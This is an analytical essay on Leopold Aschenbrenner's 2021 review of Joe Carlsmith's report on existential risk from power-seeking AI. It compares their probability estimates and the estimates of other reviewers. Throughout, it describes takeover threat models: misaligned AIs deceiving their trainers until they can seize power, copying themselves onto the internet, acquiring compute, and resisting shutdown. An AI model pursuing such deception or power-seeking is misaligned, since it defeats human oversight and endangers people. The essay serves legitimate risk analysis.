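# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 0.5% estimate: his review of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

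## Carlsmith's report and how the review reached 0.5%

In the summer of 2021, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher in the economics of growth, reviewed a draft report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had estimated a chance of about 5% that misaligned artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Aschenbrenner's estimate was about 0.5%. An existential catastrophe is an event, such as human extinction, that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. Aschenbrenner used Carlsmith's argument and kept three of its six probabilities, so the tenfold difference comes from the three he changed.

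### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined the danger that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives and seek power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. Such systems would differ from most technology, which does passive harm when it fails. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread. Carlsmith used the term power-seeking misalignment, or PS-misalignment, for a system's tendency to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. His argument does not cover harm from people who misuse an obedient AI.

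The systems have three properties, which Carlsmith shortened to "APS". They have advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They do agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. And they have strategic awareness, meaning that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or holding power over humans. As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith suggested that such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but models only the board, so it does not qualify. An APS system need not be superintelligent, and Carlsmith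 said that he had erred on the side of including weaker systems.

His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070:

1. **Timelines.** It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
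4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. **Disempowerment.** The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. **Catastrophe.** This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Every figure after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance. Carlsmith compared that damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He thought losses on this scale were still far from the end of human control, but that a world that had let things go so far would be in serious trouble. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the 95% for catastrophe.

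Because the figures are conditional, multiplying them gives the overall probability, 5.1%. Carlsmith rounded this to about 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He also called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. Aschenbrenner's 0.5% is below every best guess Carlsmith gave, but above the total from Carlsmith's most optimistic inputs. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. People who say Aschenbrenner's estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's are using the 2021 figure.

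### The review and its arithmetic

Open Philanthropy asked several outside readers to review the draft and sent them a questionnaire asking for a rough probability for each premise. Aschenbrenner's answers, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), are dated 10 August 2021 and give his views "as of ~July 2021". He described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate". He had graduated from Columbia University that year as valedictorian and was a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where his working paper *Existential risk and growth* (2020) modelled how economic growth affects the risk of human extinction.

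The review became public on 16 December 2021, when Carlsmith (2021) posted links to it and other reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. By then he had written replies between Aschenbrenner's paragraphs, so the published text is closer to a debate than to a form. The exchange is sometimes dated 2022, the year Carlsmith's report went on the preprint server arXiv, but Aschenbrenner wrote the review in the summer of 2021.

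Aschenbrenner's calculation is

0.25 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0052,

or 0.52%. He also worked out the result with Carlsmith's 65% for timelines in place of his own 25%. That comes to 1.35%, which he gave as "~1.3%". The table shows both men's figures, with the running product after each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Aschenbrenner | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
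| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 25% | 25% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 40% | 8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 65% | 5.2% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 20% | 1.04% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 50% | 0.52% |

Aschenbrenner's 0.5% results from three moderate disagreements with Carlsmith, all in the same direction. Using only Aschenbrenner's timelines in Carlsmith's calculation lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.0%. Using only his figure for disempowerment lowers it to 2.6%, and using only his figure for catastrophe lowers it to 2.7%. Together, the changes divide the total by 2.6, 2 and 1.9, a combined factor of just under ten.

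Aschenbrenner's biggest cut is to the timelines estimate. This is a little surprising, since he wrote at the top of the review that his "two main disagreements" were about correction (whether people would stop a misaligned system in time) and about catastrophe. The timelines cut also differs from the others, because if APS systems arrive in 2080 instead of 2060, a catastrophe they cause is left out of the total but is no less likely. Dividing each man's total by his timelines figure gives his estimate of the risk if these systems can be built before 2070, which is 7.9% for Carlsmith and 2.1% for Aschenbrenner. They therefore differ by a factor of about four on the danger itself, and the rest of the tenfold gap between their totals comes from timelines.

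The remaining factor of four comes entirely from his view that people would probably stop a misaligned AI, and that one they failed to stop might not do much harm. It is hard to separate the effects of those two reasons, though. Aschenbrenner said his 20% mostly covered catastrophic disempowerment, and that he would have put the last figure below 50% if he had included milder cases. Because he and Carlsmith were not estimating quite the same thing at those two steps, the product of the two estimates is more reliable than either one alone, and the one-at-a-time figures above for disempowerment and catastrophe are only rough.

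Aschenbrenner's 0.5% is a rough estimate. The questionnaire asked only for a "loose sense" of what each reviewer thought, and he answered tentatively, writing that he "might" put 25% on timelines and typing a question mark after both the 20% and the 50%. He adopted the other three figures from Carlsmith. He agreed with the 80% and wrote that he would "accept" the 40% and the 65%, adding that for the 40% he had mostly mild misalignment in mind. The 0.5% is therefore better read as an edit of Carlsmith's estimate than as a second, independent one. If Carlsmith's figures for those three premises were too low, Aschenbrenner's total is too low by the same proportion.

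Aschenbrenner was also estimating only the probability of catastrophe by 2070 in scenarios where all six premises hold, which is narrower than the overall probability of AI doom. For this reason, Carlsmith treated the product of his own probabilities as a lower bound. Aschenbrenner made no such adjustment, and he was not asked to on the form.

### Timelines: why 25%

Carlsmith did not try to argue for his 65% in detail. He drew on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070, and on the public forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was then 2038. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but he found anything under about 10% "weirdly confident". He would therefore have considered 25% well within reason.

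Aschenbrenner's reason for going lower was not that he expected AI in general to be slow. He thought that most of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness, and that long-range planning of this sort was much harder than human-level command of language. An interview from that June fits this closely. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner in conversation with Ben Yeoh* he called it plausible that a human-level language model in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's text-predicting system, would arrive within five to ten years. He expected its effects to be perhaps on the scale of the internet, and "much less transformative than people think", though he stressed how uncertain he was. So in his picture fluent, useful AI comes soon and strategic planners come much later, if they come before 2070 at all. (He later shortened these timelines a great deal.)

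He thought the order of arrival affected safety as well as the date. If APS systems come late, the world will already have human-level language models and many very capable narrow systems, which people can use to defend themselves and to work on alignment. He suggested that superintelligent "oracles", systems that answer questions but do not act, might help to align the planners. This safety argument affects the 20% for disempowerment, later in the calculation, and not the 25%.

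In his reply, Carlsmith agreed that the planning he had in mind probably had to be quite sophisticated, and that human-level language ability does not directly imply it. But he wrote that he was "explicitly forecasting something more advanced than human-level language models", so he had already accounted for that gap in his 65%. He also agreed that oracles would help a lot if people could get them. But he doubted whether anyone could build oracles that answered honestly and did not drift into pursuing long-term goals of their own, and whether their help would be enough as more and more groups became able to build APS systems. He did not respond to the 25% figure itself.

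Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith may not have been forecasting the same kind of machine. Aschenbrenner explained advanced planning with an example of deception, in which an AI has to look harmless in testing and through years of wide deployment, and coordinate with other AIs doing the same, until it has enough power to reveal its aims. Carlsmith's definition requires nothing like this. A system can meet it by understanding, roughly as well as a person does, what would happen if it resisted shutdown. If Aschenbrenner's 25% is for something closer to the AI in his example, then it is a lower number for a more demanding event, and part of the disagreement is only about definitions. But a machine that can deceive everyone for years is harder to stop than an ordinary APS system, so someone using the stricter definition should raise the later conditional probabilities. Aschenbrenner left three of the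 five unchanged and lowered the other two.

Another difficulty comes from Carlsmith's report rather than his replies. He argued there that planning and strategic awareness might appear as by-products of training. A sufficiently sophisticated system trained only to predict text could come to make plans internally, using a broad model of the world, without anyone intending it. Training on huge quantities of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its situation. If he is right, the long interval that Aschenbrenner was counting on between a human-level language model and an APS system may not exist. Carlsmith offered this as a possibility and gave it less weight than other considerations, but it appears in the section on incentives, which Aschenbrenner said he found persuasive.

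### Incentives: why he kept 80%

Carlsmith used the word "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are flammable, he would say there are incentives to build flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. He gave three reasons to expect such incentives to build APS systems. The first is that planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks. The second is that training an APS system may be the most efficient way to automate a task that doesn't need one. The third is the by-products just described. He assigned 20% to the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of them APS even in combination, would do nearly all the work.

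Aschenbrenner put most weight on usefulness, as Carlsmith had, and added an argument from his own field. He found it quite plausible that AI could cause explosive economic growth only through APS systems. He suspected that oracles and similar tools would complement human labour rather than substitute for it. He did not spell out why this matters, but the growth theory he had described to Yeoh in June gives a reason. In the models he favoured, new ideas get harder and harder to find, so an economy can keep growing only if more and more people look for them. Tools that make each researcher more productive help, but the number of researchers still limits growth unless machines can replace them. Aschenbrenner concluded that if explosive growth did require APS systems, the incentives to build them would be "extremely large".

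The AI he expected soon was the complementary kind, which also explains how he could call growth of 20% a year one of people's "crazy ideas" in June and write about explosive growth in the review a few weeks later.

But the argument is in tension with his timelines. In Carlsmith's report, the first step is whether it will become possible to build APS systems, and the second is whether anybody would want to. In practice, the prospect of explosive growth would draw money and talent into the problem long before anyone had solved it, and so bring the date forward. The six-step multiplication has no separate place for this effect, so it has to be included in the first probability. Someone who believes that APS systems are the only way to explosive growth therefore has a reason to assign a higher probability to their arriving by 2070, and Aschenbrenner did not say whether his 25% already allowed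 for this.

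## Why he expected misaligned AI to be stopped, or to do less harm

Aschenbrenner could easily imagine AI doing damage on the scale of climate change. He wrote that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI, so he accepted Carlsmith's 65% estimate for high-impact failures. He disagreed with Carlsmith about how easily people would stop such a system and how bad things would be if they failed.

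### Competition as a check

Aschenbrenner saw human society as "a collection of depraved agents", meaning individuals, groups and nations that keep each other in check by competing. One of his examples was China, which he described as an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military, bad values and probably an appetite for power. He thought this was close to a worst-case version of what Carlsmith feared. China worried him a good deal, but he thought competition was generally very good at restraining agents like it. His other example was Amazon, which has enormous power and aims that differ from those of humanity as a whole, but which society still manages to steer more or less towards what people want. He expected the same to happen with AI, because an APS system would arrive in a multipolar world, where many actors and AI systems hold comparable power.

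Carlsmith replied that AI systems can hold each other in check while humans lose power. No single human rules the world, and human institutions compete with each other, but chimpanzees have still lost power to humans as a whole. He imagined a world of very powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none can dominate. But if humans can't compete with any of them, humans still lose power, and the AI systems organise the future around clicks.

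The outcome then depends on whether people and the tools they control can stay competitive. Carlsmith saw two ways this could happen. People might learn to build aligned APS systems that are as effective as misaligned ones. He wrote that this would be great but might be too difficult, because making a system safe may also make it slower, weaker or more expensive (AI researchers call this an "alignment tax"). Or people might fail to align APS systems but have enough other advantages, such as narrow AI tools, control over computing power, existing armies, and whatever useful work they can get out of misaligned systems. Carlsmith called this "a temporary fix if it works at all", since the misaligned systems would keep improving. He guessed that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about how much these other advantages would help.

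Aschenbrenner's examples of China and Amazon are good evidence that society can live with misaligned agents of roughly its own ability. Some APS systems fit that description, because Carlsmith's definition includes fairly weak ones. The examples are much weaker evidence about systems far more capable than the people trying to restrain them. Carlsmith had pointed out in his report that states and companies, however large, are still limited by human abilities and guided by human values. He also discussed an ordinary contractor who cares only about his own income. His employer pays him for his work, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to deter theft. This works well, but it would stop working if the contractor became far better than everyone else at hacking or avoiding detection.

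### Using AI against AI

Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to arrive late, by which time defenders would have powerful AI too. He thought a rogue AI would need to hack into infrastructure and armies, and that narrow AIs built for cyber-defence would be there to stop it.

Carlsmith agreed that such defences would help a lot if they worked. But he thought that attackers might have the advantage, and that an AI could also gain power by deceiving, persuading, threatening or trading with people. He expected APS systems to be better than narrow tools at science, strategy and most other things that bring power, because they can plan and they understand their situation. He admitted that this was an assumption, and said it would be "a big source of comfort" if it turned out to be false.

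Aschenbrenner's view of incentives makes the assumption hard for him to reject. He had suggested that explosive economic growth requires APS systems. If so, anyone relying on narrow tools would fall further and further behind in wealth and research. Narrow AI might still be excellent at a particular job, such as finding security flaws in software. But it is difficult to believe both that explosive growth requires APS systems and that people could hold their own against such systems without having any.

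He also thought people could set AI systems against each other. Alignment might be hard, but he did not expect it to be very hard to tell one system to counter another's hacking, disinformation or robot army. Carlsmith questioned this confidence. A misaligned system will, by definition, try to seize power in some situations, so its owners have to control its opportunities and incentives well enough that it fights the other system without seizing power itself. This is very close to the problem they have already failed to solve. If they want their system to win, they will also be tempted to give it more resources and more freedom to act.

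Aschenbrenner found it implausible that so many different systems would all go wrong in the same way. Carlsmith saw an obvious common cause. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. The same could happen if people had a method that worked only on weaker systems, or one that made systems too expensive to compete.

Their views were closer on whether AI would help to solve alignment. Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening incident that people managed to contain, followed by a moratorium on APS systems while researchers used narrower AI to find a solution. Carlsmith agreed that help from early, less dangerous systems was one of the main ways things could go well. He had less faith in the moratorium, because the AI would have to be dangerous enough to make the world halt a hugely profitable industry but not capable enough to succeed, and he thought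 there might be few such systems. In his report, Carlsmith also warned that people might learn the wrong lesson from early incidents. Punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will also get caught less often, which could look like progress on safety.

### Cutting off compute, and society's caution

AI runs on computer chips in buildings, and Aschenbrenner thought this made it unusually easy to stop by force. If a rogue system started taking over, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips and Tomahawk missiles could destroy its data centres. He thought an AI would need most, or at least a large fraction, of the world's computing power to take over the world, and he saw no reason why people would let it.

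Carlsmith answered that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system might not need a big share of the world's chips to do something very dangerous, such as building a biological weapon. It could buy or steal computing power, hide its equipment, or persuade people to help. There might be many such systems, some working inside companies and governments. The people able to cut off the chips might not be sure enough that anything was wrong, or might think they would lose too much by acting.

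Later work at the think tank RAND partly supports these doubts. Michael Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three ways the United States might fight an AI that had already spread around the world: destroying electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI against it. All three had uncertain chances of success and could do a great deal of collateral damage. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises (2025), participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was working out who was behind the attack, which fits Carlsmith's point that officials may not be confident enough to act. But both studies assume the AI is already loose. If it is still confined to a few known data centres,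 Aschenbrenner's plan looks much better.

He also thought governments would act quickly, because he saw society as far too cautious about new technology. Regulators had halted use of the Johnson & Johnson Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, and he thought they could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given any country that ran them a huge competitive advantage. He also wrote that no country had tried selling a vaccine on the open market before about December 2020.

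The challenge trials are the stronger example. Carlsmith worried that among many competing AI developers a few would be reckless, but no country ran a challenge trial that year, though any that did stood to gain a great deal. The release of the vaccines is a weaker example, because Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large final trials, and China was already giving people vaccines under emergency rules. Carlsmith accepted that caution about new technology was helpful, though he mentioned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as a case where people had not been cautious. His report already included several cases of restraint, such as the retreat from nuclear power after accidents and the refusal to clone humans. Still, the American pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine lasted only about ten days, and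 other vaccines were available. Shutting down AI systems that companies and armies had come to depend on would be much more disruptive.

### The two exceptions: foom and long-run deception

Aschenbrenner granted that people might fail to stop a misaligned AI in two kinds of case. One is "foom", a jump in capability so fast that a single system or project outstrips everyone else. If somebody in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's, he wrote, "we are doomed". He thought people who worried about an AI much smarter than everyone else were usually assuming a scenario like this.

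Carlsmith called the garage story a straw man, but he did think one system or group might come to dominate. An actor with a realistic lead in AI might be able to use it to pull further ahead in science, strategy and AI research itself, until it had what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take over the world. Carlsmith admitted that anyone who believes this has to explain why no country or company has done it already. He thought the explanation might be that future technology would be more powerful and would change faster. (By 2024 Aschenbrenner himself expected an intelligence explosion.)

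The other exception is long-run, correlated deception. Suppose an AI seems harmless, competition pushes everyone to adopt it, and people gradually give it control of everything, including the military. If it reveals its real aims ten years later, Aschenbrenner wrote, "then we are indeed screwed". But he found this scenario hard to believe. The AI would have to look harmless throughout training, testing and many years of use. Rival powers would have to adopt it too, so that China, for example, would be running American systems. And it would need control of all the world's militaries, since one large opposing force might stop it.

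He thought the story was no more plausible with many AIs than with one. They would all have to be misaligned in a similar way from the start and work together to hide it. Any of them might make a mistake or expose the others. American and Chinese military AIs would have to cooperate, even though their makers would have very strong reasons to point them at each other.

Carlsmith replied that his argument didn't depend on anything like this. He thought Aschenbrenner was conflating correlated misalignment, correlated deception and active collaboration. He found correlated misalignment, in which many systems have bad objectives at once, very plausible for the reason he had already given. If it happened, he also expected a lot of deception, because a misaligned system with long-term goals has an obvious reason to behave well until it can get away with behaving badly. He did not expect the systems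 to plan this together from the beginning, though he thought active collaboration against humans was possible.

Carlsmith wasn't sure that AI would need much deception to disempower people. In his report, he imagined scientists creating chimpanzees much smarter than humans, who will work in return for food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines, win elections and plan wars. Everyone may know that they would seize power given the chance, but people who refuse to use them lose to people who do, so the chimps' influence grows. An AI could also take power in small steps, for example by copying itself onto the internet and quietly making money. Carlsmith thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would correct every power grab short of world takeover. He expected some to go uncorrected, like many other problems the world already lives with.

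This is a good answer to the claim that catastrophe requires either foom or a decade of coordinated lying. But Carlsmith still has to explain how numerous separate power grabs by systems with different goals add up to a permanent loss of power for nearly everyone. He accepted in his replies that humans would probably be able to bargain and trade with some misaligned AIs, and he found this comforting. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he wrote that if the AIs cooperate against humans, someone has to explain why they would choose that over a deal with humans, and if they go rogue separately, why they do it so close together that people can't deal with one before the next. He also called his 2021 report "somewhat guilty" of neglecting whether seeking power would be worth it for an AI overall. He still thought it dangerous to rely on powerful AIs to restrain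 another one, since they might join it, or each stop taking orders for reasons of their own.

Aschenbrenner found a real gap in the argument, and someone who takes it seriously could reasonably halve Carlsmith's 40% estimate. His view that foom and long-run deception are the only serious dangers is harder to defend.

### Subtle misalignment

Aschenbrenner's other main disagreement was about how bad a takeover would be. He argued that people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and would usually win. So if an AI took over, it would probably be one that people didn't mind very much because its goals were only slightly off, a problem he called subtle misalignment.

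Aschenbrenner's example was an AI with the goal "maximize GDP". It understands what GDP is, so it doesn't just hack the statistics. GDP is a pretty good proxy for human welfare, so the result is pretty good too, although the AI might neglect opera because it doesn't see the value of culture. He thought human society was already doing something like this, and the AI might do better, for example by making humanity more likely to settle space. He compared the most likely kind of AI takeover to a victory for a political party you dislike rather than a victory for the Nazis.

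Carlsmith disagreed first about how people would lose power. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if he is right that misaligned AI would be easy to correct, so that people would lose control mainly when they didn't care much about keeping it. Carlsmith expected that in most cases they would care a great deal and be unable to stop what was happening. If so, there is no reason to expect the winning AI to be mild.

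Carlsmith also doubted that slightly wrong goals would lead to a fairly good future. He cited value fragility, the idea that a powerful system pursuing almost the right values could produce a future of very little value. He linked to *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". GDP goes along with human welfare only under familiar conditions. An economy of machines trading with each other could have an enormous GDP and no people in it. In his report, Carlsmith gave a small, real example of the same problem. Researchers rewarded an AI for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and keep hitting the same blocks.

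Carlsmith said there were important open questions about value fragility, some of them raised by Aschenbrenner's remarks on how far humans are aligned with each other. People's values differ, yet most people would not call a future built on their neighbour's values worthless. The outcome also depends heavily on how hard the AI pursues its goal. A system that aimed for steady growth within something like today's economy might lead to the kind of future Aschenbrenner hoped for, but one that sought the highest GDP physically possible probably would not. Carlsmith suspected that Aschenbrenner was also pessimistic about where humanity was heading without AI, and he granted that enough such pessimism would make losing control seem less of a disaster.

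### Whether AI might have better values

Aschenbrenner also thought an AI might have better values than people. Evolution is a "very naive, dumb optimization algorithm", he wrote, but it produced humans with a sophisticated morality, and he asked why training wouldn't do the same for AI. He thought a smarter AI might also be more likely to know what is right. He saw no clear way to distinguish the AI's situation from our own, so he halved the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe ("a 50% haircut").

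Carlsmith did not think that intelligence leads to good values. He cited the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. If you program an AI to lose at chess, Carlsmith wrote, making it smarter will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. It may learn exactly what people mean by "good" and still not care. But Carlsmith noted that the thesis is only about what is possible, so intelligence and good values could still tend to go together in practice.

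Carlsmith doubts that they do because of his views on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what morality is and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. He thinks the right values for us depend closely on what we happen to care about, and he saw no reason to expect a misaligned AI to care about the same things. Someone who believes that any intelligent mind would discover moral truths and then want to follow them has more reason to agree with Aschenbrenner.

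Carlsmith also didn't think evolution was an encouraging precedent. It selected for creatures that pass on their genes, but it produced people who use birth control. His report used this to show that a training process can produce a mind whose goals differ from those its designers were selecting for. Humans are pleased with how evolution turned out, but they are judging it by the values it gave them.

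Carlsmith replied that he did not think training a system to maximise clicks on a website would give it something like human morality. He also asked whether Aschenbrenner was really unsure whether the system's values or his own were more worth pursuing. If so, Carlsmith suspected that Aschenbrenner was committed to a general scepticism about morality. But the example of maximising clicks favours Carlsmith's view, because a system that learned mainly from human writing and feedback would have a better chance of picking up human values. Aschenbrenner did not make this argument.

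### What the 50% rests on

Aschenbrenner cut Carlsmith's 95% to 50% because misalignment might be subtle and because AI might have better values. But he seems to have already accounted for subtle misalignment in the previous step, where his 20% for disempowerment was "mostly counting only" catastrophic cases. That removes most of the mild cases, such as the AI that maximises GDP, before the last step. The 50% then seems to rest mainly on the argument that AI might have better values, which is also where the "haircut" appears in the review.

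This is one reading of the review. Aschenbrenner didn't say how much of the cut came from each reason, and the word "mostly" suggests that some mild cases are still in the 20%. If the reading is right, a reader who accepts everything else but rejects the better-values argument should put the 95% back:

0.25 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.0099,

or about 1.0%, nearly twice Aschenbrenner's figure.

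The 50% may be hard to accept even if the better-values argument is appealing. If the 20% covered only truly catastrophic disempowerment, the probability in the last step would have to be close to 100%. The 50% makes sense only if "catastrophic" had a looser meaning in the earlier step, such as a hostile takeover by an AI with goals very different from ours, which might still turn out well if those goals were better. Aschenbrenner noticed the problem, and wrote beside the 50% that his views no longer fitted Carlsmith's framework very well.

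## How the estimate compares with the other reviewers'

Twelve people let Carlsmith publish their reviews, and he put their probabilities in a public spreadsheet. Aschenbrenner's overall estimate is the fourth lowest. Of the other reviewers, David Thorstad, Christian Tarsney, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace are philosophers. Ben Garfinkel worked on AI governance at Oxford, and Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, and published his answers as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are AI forecasters. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist.

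| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
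| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | >77% |
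| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

Soares used a version of the argument with only three premises, so his final 95% covers the last three columns together. Some totals are not the product of the probabilities given for the premises. Kokotajlo's, for example, multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Anonymous 2 may have misread the question about catastrophe.

The median total is just under 3%, and seven of the twelve reviewers were below Carlsmith's 5%, so 0.5% is low for this group but not eccentric. The reviews are more useful for finding out why people disagree than for measuring expert opinion, because the median depends on whom Open Philanthropy invited. It chose some reviewers it knew were more optimistic or more pessimistic than Carlsmith, and found others by writing to the Global Priorities Institute, where Aschenbrenner worked. It did not prioritize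 machine-learning researchers. Two more reviewers with estimates like Soares's would have raised the median to about 6%. The reviews also date from different times. Carlsmith added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, by which time ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations.

### Similar totals, different reasons

Garfinkel's total is almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, but mainly because he doubted that alignment would be so difficult. His total would be 1.1% if he had used Carlsmith's 40% for that premise instead of his own 15%.

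Garfinkel accepted that power is useful for most goals, but doubted that this makes power-seeking hard to train away. He gave the example of a toy car that has to choose whether to start its engine. Starting it opens up nearly every path the car could take, so it is the best move for almost any goal. But if people consistently give the car negative feedback for starting the engine, it will soon learn not to. Adding more possible speeds makes the engine more useful without making the training any harder. Garfinkel thought something similar might hold for an AI that people penalised for any violence or coercion. To turn a helpful assistant into a world conqueror by trial and error, its trainers would have to keep rewarding clumsy and alarming attempts at conquest along the way. He wasn't sure whether AI was more like planes, which crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, or trousers,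 which don't explode even though nobody works to prevent it.

Carlsmith said one of his main sources of optimism was that training might remove bad forms of power-seeking. But he worried more about people rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives than about their rewarding visibly bad behaviour. For example, an AI trained to do science might come to want knowledge above all, see that its trainers would stop it from seizing resources, and behave well until they no longer could. He admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and said he would feel a lot better if he knew such deception would never happen. He had told Aschenbrenner that disempowerment might not need much deception. But his answer to Garfinkel relies heavily on deception, although each system could deceive its own trainers without coordinating with any other. Aschenbrenner was right to ask for more work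 on deception.

Garfinkel also thought that planning might raise the risk, because an AI could work out a dangerous strategy internally, without anyone seeing its failed attempts. He was unsure whether powerful planning would emerge without anyone designing it. He wrote that the most relevant evidence would be models that do dramatically better when they have more time to think. Language models that reason at length before answering have since become standard, and they perform much better with the extra reasoning, so this part of his case for optimism is weaker than it was in 2021.

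Putting Garfinkel's 15% into Aschenbrenner's calculation to combine their doubts would be a mistake. Garfinkel counted only fairly serious misalignment, while most of Aschenbrenner's 40% was for mild cases, so some of the gap between the figures comes from what each was counting.

Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. He wanted more of a positive argument that AI systems would try to take power, and he doubted that humans would lose power permanently. As he has since pointed out, a toad would also be better able to achieve its goals with more resources, but that doesn't mean it will try to disempower humanity. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but a much weaker reason to be 99.9% confident about how people will build machines that did not exist when he wrote.

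Wallace's 2% is fairly close to Aschenbrenner's 0.5% largely because Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would become possible by 2070. If they do, his estimate of the risk is about 17% to 20%, compared with about 2% for Aschenbrenner and 8% for Carlsmith, so he was much more worried about these systems than either of them. Still, he suspected that people would learn to understand APS systems' goals as they learned to build them, and he doubted that people would teach them goals through anything as crude as training data. So far, developers have relied heavily on training data.

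Doing the same division for every reviewer raises the median from just under 3% to about 10%, and Aschenbrenner's estimate is still the fourth lowest. His long timelines lower his total, but they don't explain why he is near the bottom of the table. These conditional figures are also more useful today because AI has advanced much faster than someone who gave APS systems a 25% chance by 2070 would have expected.

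Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe does set him apart, as the lowest usable answer to that question. Garfinkel gave 75%, partly for a reason like Aschenbrenner's. He imagined an AI that behaved like a benign dictator, good in most ways except that it refused to give up power. He also thought that people might mistreat AI systems so badly that losing control by accident would be morally better than keeping it. Tarsney, at 80%, thought that humans might have been wrong not to give the systems power in the first place. None of this requires AI to have better values than people in general.

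Soares and Kokotajlo, whose estimates were at the high end, disagreed with Aschenbrenner most strongly about whether people would correct their mistakes. Kokotajlo thought there were many ways the world might never get a useful warning. If misaligned AI did serious damage, he put the chance that it would go on to disempower humanity at 95%. Soares expected an advanced AI to be able to invent weapons such as self-replicating nanomachines, mostly by thinking. He expected alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between the first team building a dangerous system and somebody deploying one, though not extraordinarily hard. He also expected people to handle the situation badly. For example, a lab might catch its AI planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans stopped showing up.

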